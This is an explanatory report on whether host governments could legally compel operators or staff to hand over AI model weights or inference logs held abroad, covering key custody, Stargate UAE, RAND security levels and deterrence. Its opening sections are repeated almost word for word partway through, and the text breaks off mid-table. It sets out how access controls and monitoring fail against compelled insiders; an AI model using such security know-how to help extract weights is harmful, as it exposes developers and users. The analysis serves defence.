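# Legal compulsion and the confidentiality of AI model weights held abroad

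## What is stored when an AI model runs in another country

An AI model that answers questions or writes software consists mostly of model weights, the numbers its developer produced by training it on large amounts of text and other data. To serve customers around the world, developers keep working copies of these weights in data centres in several countries. The government of the country where a data centre stands, called the host government, can give binding orders to the building's owner, the people who work there and the operator, which is the company that runs the data centre or the cloud service. Legal compulsion means such an order, backed by legal authority and a penalty for refusing. The developer's home government, in the country where it has its headquarters, also has powers over the developer and sometimes over the operator.

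Whether a legal order could force disclosure of a model's weights, or the records of what people asked it, depends first on what is stored on the disks, what form it is in, and who can read it.

### Weights, logs and keys

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The software cuts a user's text into short pieces called tokens, turns them into numbers and multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Every round uses the weights, so they have to be in the memory of the chips running the model. A developer could in principle keep some layers in its home country, but then data would have to travel between the two countries and back for each token before work on the next could begin.

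The weights file is small relative to its value. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The leading chips of 2025 each hold somewhat under 300 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size needs at least four just to load, and many more to serve a large public. Running the model also requires its architecture (the description of how the weights fit together) and serving software that feeds requests in and sends answers out. A server that runs the model already has both, while someone who copied only the weights might have to reconstruct them.

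Someone who holds all of this can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can train it to stop refusing requests, or search it for as long as they like for weaknesses that the developer's public service shares. The developer cannot cut off their access or recall the copy. The holder does not get the training data, the training methods or the next model, so the copy loses value as newer models come out.

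Once a developer has published a model's weights for download, they are no longer confidential, and a host government can download them like anyone else. But if a bank trains a published model further on its own files, the resulting weights are private. Its employees' conversations with the model are also as sensitive as they would be with any other model.

Those conversations may be kept as inference logs, which are stored records of what users sent to a model, what it answered, and when. Whether logs exist varies by model and by setting. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock, and AWS's *Data retention* explains the rules. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two models from the American developer Anthropic, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition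 of access. Customers who have set Bedrock to keep nothing get an error from these models unless they have negotiated an exemption. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing for review, whatever the setting. If a customer lets Bedrock route requests between regions, the log stays in the region that processed the request, so the record of a question typed in Frankfurt and answered in Dublin would be stored in Ireland.

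Buyers can easily misjudge what is stored, because AWS's help article *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that Bedrock stores neither inputs nor outputs, which is not true of the two Fable models. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the two companies were fighting over "zero data retention" policies. Under zero retention, no archive of requests is kept, but the text of each new request still passes through the machine running the model.

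Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a secret number typically 32 bytes long, can restore it. A seized disk of encrypted weights is useless without the key, so a demand for the weights has to reach someone who can supply it. Key custody (who holds the keys, in which country, and under whose orders) therefore matters as much as the location of the disk. Operators routinely encrypt weights in storage and on the network. During inference, however, the chips need the weights decrypted, and on an ordinary server whoever fully controls the machine can read them from memory. Confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's operator, is meant to prevent this.

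### Why developers place models abroad

Running a model closer to its users reduces delay. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), about a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, says that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip over that distance takes at least 32 milliseconds, compared with 110 or more between Abu Dhabi and the US east coast. The difference matters little for a written answer that takes several seconds to produce, but it matters more for spoken conversation and for AI agents that make hundreds of requests one after another.

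Electricity is probably the more important reason. A large AI site can draw gigawatts of power. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States and that some counties have stopped approving data centres. Other governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies. The paper concedes that the United States still connects new sites faster than most countries. Developers also have a financial reason to build abroad, because they depend on private capital, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE have put sovereign wealth into AI infrastructure.

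Data residency rules, which require certain data to stay in a country or inside an organisation, also affect where weights are stored. The rules apply only to users' data, but if that data can't be sent to the model, the weights have to be moved to where the data is. In December 2026 AWS began offering Anthropic's and OpenAI's models inside customers' own data centres, and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) gave strict residency requirements as the reason.

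### Four arrangements

The simplest case is a developer that runs its model in its own data centre. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and runs data centres outside the United States, so a single corporate group can control the machines and encryption keys and employ the staff. A host government that wants access to the weights then has only that group to deal with.

Most developers have no such fleet and rent space in an American cloud company's foreign region, a group of data centres sold as one location. The developer may not have access to its own model there. According to AWS's help article, Bedrock keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter. This protects customers' prompts from the developer, and it also means that AWS holds the weights. AWS's customers can use keys they manage themselves to encrypt models they have customised,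 but they manage those keys in AWS's own key service.

Microsoft's UAE business is an example of such a region. In November 2025 Microsoft said that its chips there served models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its team in the country had almost 1,000 employees and related staff, nearly 100 of them engineers. Local courts and police can reach these people. Part of that capacity is also in buildings Microsoft does not own. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes Microsoft running its Azure cloud in data centres that belong to G42, an Emirati AI company, under a binding agreement between the two firms that sends disputes to arbitration in London.

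Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster on the Abu Dhabi campus, is the clearest example of a site owned by a state-linked firm. G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, as Reuters noted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The partners' launch statement, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), says that G42 will build the cluster and that OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it.

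"Operate" covers two jobs here, because the Emirati side owns and runs the facility while the American firms were expected to run the models, software and cloud services on top, according to Chavez as of October 2025. Chavez found no binding agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42, and the details of operational governance were still pending. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the research group Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips as well. Neither the launch statement nor OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, mentions who will hold the encryption keys.

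Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, totalling 200 megawatts, were complete by 8 December 2026. Their completion does not show that any weights have arrived. After Iranian strikes damaged three AWS data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, Emirati officials began considering spreading the rest of the campus across a network of sites around the country, some of them underground, though G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

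In the fourth arrangement, the model runs on the customer's premises. Google installs and manages hardware in the customer's data centre, as Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes, and Google Cloud also lets customers buy suitable Nvidia machines through their own suppliers. Some installations stay connected to Google, and others are air-gapped, with no link to outside networks. If the customer is a ministry, the host government already has physical access to the machine and needs no legal order to get it. That may be why Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* points readers to confidential computing as protection for weights and prompts while they are in use.

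| Arrangement | Owns the building | Operates the machines | Holds the keys | Employs the local staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site | Developer, or a landlord | Developer | Developer | Developer's local subsidiary and contractors |
| Foreign region of an American cloud company | Cloud company, or a landlord such as G42 | Cloud company | Usually the cloud company; customers control some keys through its key service | Cloud company's local subsidiary and contractors |
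| State-linked site (Stargate UAE) | G42 | G42 for the facility; OpenAI and Oracle for the computing | Not stated in the launch announcements | G42 for the facility; not stated for OpenAI and Oracle |
| Customer's premises | Customer | Cloud company or customer, depending on the product | Depends on the product | Customer, with visits from the supplier |

The entries in the first, second and fourth rows describe the usual pattern, but individual contracts differ. The distinction between the columns matters for compulsion because each gives access to different things. The owner of a building can hand over disks or cut the power but cannot decrypt anything. The operator of the machines may be able to read the weights while they are in use. A local engineer may have no keys but still be the only person a local court can reach.

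### Who operates the data centres outside the United States

Companies publish little about these arrangements, so any count is rough. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. In mid-2024 they asked the AI search tool Perplexity a standard question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and reviewed every entry manually. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided the cloud service. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment, which totalled $360 billion, to approximate computing capacity.

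| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic companies (outside China) | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | negligible |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

Among projects said to involve AI, American firms' share rises to 27% of projects and 56% of value. Their projects are therefore much larger on average than other firms' projects.

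The last row is the main weakness. The American share of value could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the unattributed money belongs to American-operated sites, to 84%, if all of it does. Richardson and colleagues estimate the share at about 75% among projects with a known operator. Many projects also had no published investment figure, and China's projects are probably undercounted. The search question asked about "sovereign" projects, so it likely missed some ordinary commercial cloud regions, though I would guess this is a modest problem.

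## What is stored when an AI model runs in another country

An AI model consists mostly of model weights, the numbers its developer produced by training it on large amounts of text and other data. To serve customers around the world, developers keep working copies of the weights in data centres in several countries. The host government, in the country where a data centre stands, can give binding orders to the building's owner, the people who work there and the operator, the company that runs the data centre or the cloud service. Legal compulsion is an order of this kind, backed by legal authority and a penalty for refusing. The developer's home government, in the country where it has its headquarters, also has powers over the developer and sometimes over the operator.

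Whether a legal order could force the disclosure of a model's weights, or of the records of what people asked it, depends first on what is stored on the disks, in what form, and who can read it.

### Weights, logs and keys

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The software cuts a user's text into short pieces called tokens, turns them into numbers and multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Every round uses the weights, so they have to be in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. A developer could in principle keep some layers in its own country, but then each token would require a round trip between the two countries before the software could start on the next.

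A model's weights take up little storage relative to their value. A trillion weights at one byte each fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The leading chips of 2025 each hold somewhat under 300 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size needs at least four just to load, and many more to serve a large number of users. Running the model also requires its architecture (the description of how the weights fit together) and serving software that feeds requests in and sends answers out. A server that runs the model already has both, while someone who copied only the weights might have to reconstruct them.

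Anyone who holds all of this can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can train away its refusals, or search it at leisure for weaknesses that also work against the developer's public service. The developer cannot recall the copy. The holder does not get the training data, the training methods or the next model, so the copy loses value as newer models come out.

When a developer has published a model's weights, they are no longer secret, and a host government can download them like anyone else. But if a bank, for example, trains a published model further on its own files, the resulting weights are private, and its employees' conversations with the model are as sensitive as they would be with any other model.

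Those conversations may survive as inference logs, which record what users sent to a model, what it answered, and when. Whether logs exist varies by model and by setting. *Data retention*, published by Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sets out the rules for Bedrock, a service that sells access to many developers' models. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, from the American developer Anthropic, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and AWS staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. A customer who has set Bedrock to keep nothing gets an error from these models, unless it has negotiated an exemption. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, whatever the setting. If a customer lets Bedrock route requests between regions, the log stays in the region that processed the request, so a question sent from Frankfurt and answered in Dublin would leave its record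 in Ireland.

Buyers can easily misjudge what is stored, because AWS's help article *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* still says, without exception, that Bedrock stores neither inputs nor outputs, which is not true of the two Fable models. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reported that the two developers were fighting over "zero data retention" policies. Zero retention removes the archive of past requests, but the text of each new request still passes through the machine.

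Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a secret number typically 32 bytes long, can restore it. Operators routinely encrypt weights in storage and on the network. A disk of encrypted weights is useless without the key, so a legal demand for the disk must also reach someone who can supply the key. Key custody (who holds the keys, in which country, and under whose orders) therefore matters as much as the location of the disk. During inference, however, the chips need the weights unencrypted, and on an ordinary server anyone who fully controls the machine can read them from memory. Confidential computing tries to prevent this with hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's operator.

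### Why developers place models abroad

Running an AI model closer to its users reduces delay. When the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the U.S. Department of Commerce advertised in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip over that distance takes at least 32 milliseconds, compared with 110 or more between Abu Dhabi and the US east coast. The difference is slight for a written answer that takes several seconds to produce, but it matters more in spoken conversation and for AI agents that make hundreds of requests one after another.

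Electricity is probably the more important reason to build abroad. A large AI site can draw gigawatts of power. In *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Brookings points out that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States and that some counties there have halted new data centres. Other governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies. The argument is limited, however, because Brookings also says the United States still gets power to new sites faster than most countries do. Funding is another reason to build abroad, since Saudi Arabia and the UAE have put sovereign wealth into AI infrastructure while several developers rely on private capital.

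Data residency rules, which require certain data to stay in a country or inside an organisation, also affect where weights are stored. The rules cover users' data, not the weights, but if the data can't leave, the model has to run where the data is kept. In December 2026 AWS extended its AI Factories product to offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models inside customers' own data centres. *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, 2026) linked the move to customers with strict residency requirements.

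### Four arrangements

The simplest case is a developer running its model in its own data centre. Google develops the Gemini models and also runs data centres outside the United States, so it can keep the machines, encryption keys and staff within one corporate group. A host government seeking access then has only one company to deal with.

Many developers have no such fleet and rely on a foreign region of an American cloud company, meaning a group of data centres that the company sells as one location. These developers may not have access to their own models. On AWS's Bedrock service, according to an AWS help article, each developer's models are kept in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter. This protects customers' prompts from the developer, but it also means that AWS holds the weights. Customers who customise a model can encrypt their version with keys they manage themselves,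 though they must do so in AWS's own key service.

Microsoft's business in the UAE illustrates what such a region involves. In November 2025 Microsoft said that its chips there served models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its team in the country had almost 1,000 employees and related staff, nearly 100 of them engineers. Local courts and police can reach these people. Part of that capacity is also in another company's buildings. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes Microsoft running its Azure cloud inside data centres that belong to G42, an Emirati AI company, under a binding agreement between the two firms that allows for arbitration in London.

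Stargate UAE is the clearest example of a site owned by a state-linked firm. It is a one-gigawatt computing cluster on the Abu Dhabi campus, and G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, as Reuters noted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The partners announced in SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it.

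"Operate" here can mean running the facility or running the services hosted there. According to Chavez, as of October 2025 the Emirati side owned and ran the facility, while the American firms expected to run the models, software and cloud services. Chavez found no binding agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42, and the partners had not yet settled the details of operational governance. Epoch AI judges in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that G42 probably owns the chips too. The partners did not say in their launch statement who holds the encryption keys, nor did OpenAI in *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

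Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts between them, were complete by 8 December 2026. Their completion is not evidence that any weights have arrived. Iranian strikes damaged three AWS data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, and people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the rest of the project would probably become a network of sites across the UAE, some perhaps underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

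In the fourth arrangement, the model runs on the customer's premises. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes hardware that Google installs and manages in the customer's data centre. Customers can also buy suitable Nvidia machines through their own suppliers. Some installations stay connected to Google, while others are air-gapped, with no link to outside networks. If the customer is a ministry, the host government already has physical access to the machine and needs no legal order to get it. That access is a good reason for Google to recommend confidential computing for both weights and prompts, as it does in *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*.

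| Arrangement | Owns the building | Operates the machines | Holds the keys | Employs the local staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site | Developer, or a landlord | Developer | Developer | Developer's local subsidiary and contractors |
| Foreign region of an American cloud company | Cloud company, or a landlord such as G42 | Cloud company | Usually the cloud company; customers control some keys through its key service | Cloud company's local subsidiary and contractors |
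| State-linked site (Stargate UAE) | G42 | G42 for the facility; OpenAI and Oracle for the computing | Not in the launch announcements | G42 for the facility; unclear for the computing |
| Customer's premises | Customer | Cloud company or customer, depending on the product | Depends on the product | Customer, with visits from the supplier |

Apart from Stargate UAE, the rows describe the usual pattern, and individual contracts differ. Legal compulsion can obtain different things from the party in each column. The owner of a building can hand over disks or cut the power, but cannot decrypt anything. The operator of the machines may be able to read the weights while they are in use. A local engineer may be the only person a local court can reach, but may have no keys.

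### Who operates the data centres outside the United States

Companies publish little about these arrangements, so any count is rough. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. In mid-2024, the researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity a standard question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries. They searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and reviewed every entry manually. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided the cloud service. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment, which totalled $360 billion, as a proxy for computing capacity.

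| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic companies (outside China) | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | negligible |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American firms run relatively few of the projects but many of the biggest. Their share is higher among projects with a reported AI use, at 27% of projects and 56% of value.

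The main weakness is the unattributed money in the last row of the table. The American share of value is 48% if none of that money belongs to American-operated sites and 84% if all of it does. Many projects also had no published investment figure, and the sample probably undercounts China. A search for "sovereign" projects may well have missed ordinary commercial cloud regions. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements of May 2025.

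Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government could claim legal authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, made up of the 54% in the United States and 48% of the remainder. They acknowledge that such a claim falls well short of control, because the host government also has a claim to the same machines, and the outcome depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Their "operator" category also combines roles that different companies can hold. Stargate UAE would presumably count as American-operated because Oracle and OpenAI are involved, although G42 owns the buildings and probably the chips.

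### What a host government might want

The most drastic possibility is that a government takes a copy of the model. It would need the weights in readable form, and therefore the help of whoever holds the keys or controls the running machines. It would also risk losing its supply of later models and of advanced American chips, which companies can ship to the Gulf only under US export licences with conditions.

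A regulator might want only to inspect the model, for instance to test how it handles questions about weapons or elections, or to look for hidden behaviour. It can do much of this through the same interface that customers use. Studying the model's internals requires the weights, but inspectors can do that on the developer's machines without taking anything away.

For police and intelligence services, users' conversations are probably often more valuable than the model. They can get the conversations from logs or by copying requests as they arrive, without the weights. The host government and the AI company's home government can each fear that the other will order companies to hand over this data. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE will let every Emirati government agency connect its data to the most advanced models. American companies would then be running machines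 that process the Emirati state's queries, which gives Abu Dhabi reason to worry about an order from Washington.

Finally, a host government may only want the service to continue. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited a cybersecurity risk and used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the market worldwide. Fable 5 came back in July. A country whose hospitals and ministries depended on it would have lost it for those weeks because of a decision the country had no part in. A contractual promise of uninterrupted service would not have helped, since Anthropic had to obey its home government. A copy of the model on local machines, with the keys held locally, might have helped, so a government that at first wants only reliability can end up asking for the weights.

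## What legal compulsion is and how it differs from theft

A government that wants a model may be able to order someone with access to hand it over, without hacking anything. Such an order has four parts: a legal authority, a recipient, something the recipient must provide or do, and a penalty for refusing. The authority might be a statute, a court ruling or a licence condition. The recipient might be the developer, the operator, the owner of the building or a single engineer. The order could require a copy of the weights, a key, a set of logs or a change to how the system works. Penalties include fines, loss of a licence and prison.

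As of December 2026, there is no public case of a government ordering a foreign developer to hand over closed weights (weights the developer has never published). That is weak evidence that it has never happened, since such an order would often come with a duty of secrecy. The nearest public case is the US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models. It went to a domestic company and restricted access to the models, whereas a host government would be trying to gain access. Still, all four parts are easy to see in it.

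The US government used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, as MeriTalk reported. Under that law, the Department of Commerce can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, with no public consultation, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Non-compliance carried the penalties for exporting without a licence, which can include prison if the violation is wilful. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, which went much further than the order required. *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, states that the US government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

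### Borderline cases

A spy takes data without the company's knowledge and usually breaks the law of the country where the data is. Border searches are harder to classify. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) describes how US border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on his return from Chile and pressured him into letting them search his NASA phone. RAND counts this as a way of stealing data through a physical device, but the officers had a legal power to search. It was less clear whether he had any legal duty to help them.

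An armed seizure relies on force instead of a penalty, and the soldiers need nobody's cooperation to enter. But when Myanmar's military sent soldiers into data centres on the day of its 2021 coup, it also claimed emergency powers under the constitution.

Commercial pressure means threatening to withhold something one is free to withhold, such as an investment or a contract. Under its April 2024 deal with Microsoft, G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware from its data centres, according to Lawfare. No Emirati or American statute required G42 to do this. But G42 wanted American chips, and Washington decides who may import them, so a government's power backed the private contract. In this case, the American side put pressure on the host country's company.

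Voluntary cooperation is the hardest category to separate from compulsion. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the US government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the Trump administration, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the limited release as made "at the government's request". OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Nobody has published an order or a penalty, so by the four-part definition this was cooperation, although OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products.

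### What security plans cover

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways an attacker could gain access to model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It included a method if there was evidence of real-world use, if several experts knew of cases they could not make public, or if most experts thought it likely to emerge. Five of the methods work through people: bribery, extortion, placing an agent as a job candidate, and two that come close to legal compulsion.

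RAND calls one of these two "organizational leverage attacks". An outsider gains a financial or legal hold over a company, perhaps through an investment that looks innocent, and uses it to force access. The other is "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of the company's executives cooperate, often secretly and for payment. RAND's example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used to monitor internet traffic around 2000. The example fits the definition poorly, because the FBI used Carnivore with court authorisation and the definition is about executives who choose to help. RAND also mentions, under attacks on suppliers, that a government may require a supplier by law to weaken its product. RAND's list therefore includes legal compulsion in scattered places, but RAND does not analyse it as a separate method.

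RAND acknowledges that most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign government trying to copy the weights in secret. It warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of running domestic operations.

From the list of attacks RAND derived five security levels. Each one includes the protections of the levels below it.

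| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keys in a key management system, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Several people must approve sensitive access; staff use the weights through software that makes copying hard |
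| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, no back-up route for recovering keys |

RAND's security levels rank attackers by skill, staff and money, but a host government needs little of these to issue an order. A local police officer with a valid warrant might obtain model weights that a top intelligence agency would otherwise need months to steal. In 2024 RAND judged SL5, the highest level, impossible to achieve with the technology then available, and a data centre that met every requirement of SL4 could still be exposed to a legal order.

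A draft standard for the highest security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), does not address orders from a host state. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, with budgets of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. It covers insiders, tampering by suppliers, physical break-ins, network attacks, malicious inputs to the models, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a chip's power use. The closest it comes to host-state orders is a check on whether foreign interests own or influence a supplier, taken from an existing US government catalogue of controls, and an open question about how to screen non-US citizens and staff in international offices.

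One reason may be that the draft is mainly for a company using its models internally to automate AI research. Serving customers abroad is a side issue. Still, the draft allows the secure network to span several sites and sets no rule about which countries they may be in. It also suggests that private background checks may be too weak and that developers may need their government's help with vetting. That help would make it harder for a foreign agency to plant someone, but it would also make the developer more dependent on its home government, which can issue its own orders.

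*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) catalogues risks to companies that use AI. One is that states may use national security reviews and enforcement beyond their borders to force companies to reveal AI system designs, training data, or who has access to what. It does not list weights among these items.

### Why defences against intruders fail

Access controls can check who is requesting access and what that person is allowed to do, but not why they are asking. An engineer acting under a legal order logs in from their usual desk with their own password and valid permissions, so the system decrypts the data as it is supposed to.

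Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people for any operation on the weights, so that one corrupt employee can't act alone, but a legal order can name both people. They would also cap the speed at which data can leave the network, so that copying the weights out would take impractically long. However, they would let staff move larger amounts of data on encrypted disks, because training and maintenance sometimes require it. A government that could compel the right people could get the weights out this way, though it would still need the decryption key.

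Monitoring does not help much if the people who read the alerts are under the same order. At SL4, RAND expects staff to report suspicious attempts to gain access. If the law forbids them to mention the order, telling headquarters about it becomes a crime. If they stay silent, the developer can't revoke the compelled employee's access, replace the keys, go to court or warn its customers, because it doesn't know anything has happened. Programmes for catching malicious insiders look for resentment, debt or unexplained contacts. An employee under a legal order may show none of these, and local lawyers may have advised them to comply.

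Defences are more likely to work if they leave local staff unable to help. If only the head office can release a key, an engineer in the host country cannot hand it over. The government may then serve its order on someone else, such as the company that supplies the software updates.

### Four premises and the objections to them

For a host government to obtain weights or logs by legal compulsion, four things must be true:

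1. The weights, or the keys to them, are within reach of the host's law.
2. Some legal power covers them.
3. The host gains more than it loses by using that power.
4. The company obeys, or the government can overrule it.

A data centre is normally subject to the legal powers of the country it is in. Some governments, including those of the United States and China, also claim authority over data their own companies hold abroad, as Richardson and colleagues explain. An AI developer may also be present at the site. For example, OpenAI is due to be the main tenant of Stargate UAE, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE*.

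But developers choose what to send abroad. They could keep their best models at home and accept a delay of a fraction of a second for users abroad. Some governments with sweeping powers may never host the best Western models anyway. China, for example, blocks access to them, according to The News International's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models*. This argument is good for a developer's newest and most secret models, which it may not yet be selling to anyone, but weaker for commercial models, because Microsoft was already serving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from the UAE in 2025.

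It is less certain whether a legal power covers the weights. Brookings warns that host governments, including close allies of the United States, may have powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, but it has not yet mapped those powers country by country. Legislators wrote most such laws with messages, business records and evidence of crimes in mind. Model weights are none of these, and a court might refuse to extend the law to cover them. Inference logs are much more exposed because they contain the kind of material these laws were meant for.

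How far this protects weights depends on how much discretion officials have. Before June 2026, the US government had applied export controls in AI almost entirely to chips and computing equipment. It then extended them to two finished models by letter. A host government with similarly broad powers would not need a new statute to reach weights. Legislators and regulators can also name weights in the rules they write, as the Biden administration did in its short-lived AI Diffusion Rule on exports.

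The sharpest disagreement is over whether an order would be worth it for the host government. A copied model soon becomes outdated, and taking it would put the host's supply of American chips at risk. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in May 2025 that Washington would authorise advanced data centres abroad only if they worked with operators it approved, as The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* reported. A host that drove out the operator could therefore lose the whole site. Foreign investors would also wonder what else the government might take. G42's removal of its Chinese hardware suggests that Abu Dhabi values American supply highly.

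Brookings argues, however, that host states may also gain lasting leverage over American decisions if much of the US industry comes to rely on foreign sites, because moving out would be so expensive. A host could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, Gulf governments could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. The US government might hesitate to cut off a site that American companies depend on.

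The war with Iran in 2026 changed the balance between developers and host states. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* gives an estimate that, before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. The war threatens that small lead. Without it, developers would have less reason to stay, and the host would have less leverage over them. But a host that expects developers to leave also has less to lose by issuing an order.

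The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 weakened deterrence in another way. The threat of losing access restrains a host only if good behaviour keeps the access open, and in June foreign customers lost both models through no fault of their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that countries keep lawfully obtained weights and the means to run them, so that they don't depend on continued access. Its advice is about published models and involves no compulsion, but the same reasoning makes a copy of a closed model more attractive. Deterrence probably protects weights better than it protects logs, because police in many countries demand records from technology companies every day and no host is likely to lose its chips over that.

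Finally, the developer might refuse. It can go to court, delete the local copy, withdraw the keys or leave the country, and its home government may forbid it to comply. If the host government then takes over the building, it may find only encrypted disks. Chavez found that the Gulf partnerships differ widely in how much operational control the American side keeps, so whether a refusal succeeds might depend on the site.

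The weak point is the staff, because a company can't abandon an engineer whom the police have detained as easily as it can abandon a building. Anthropic's conduct in June is some evidence of how companies behave under an order they think is wrong. It disputed the government's reasoning, and IAPP's *Thought for the week* reported that it was challenging the order, but it switched the models off in the meantime. A foreign host has less power over a developer than the developer's own government does, though a host with a gigawatt of the developer's computing capacity has more than most.

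### A worked example

The third and fourth premises can be written as two comparisons. The host issues the order if its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. The company complies if the penalty for refusing exceeds the harm of disclosure plus the penalties it expects at home. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a copy of the weights is worth $3 billion to the host, but the host loses $20 billion in cancelled chip deliveries and investment if the order becomes public. Refusing would cost the company $6 billion. Complying would cost it $4 billion in commercial harm, plus $10 billion in penalties from its home government if the order became public. Let *q* be the probability that the order becomes public. Assuming the company would comply, the host issues the order if 3 > 20*q*, that is, if *q* is below 15%. The company complies if 6 > 4 + 10*q*, that is, if *q* is below 20%.

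| Invented figures | 30% chance of exposure | 5% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Host's gain if the company complies | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Host's expected loss | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| Host's decision | No order | Order |
| Company's penalty for refusing | $6 billion | $6 billion |
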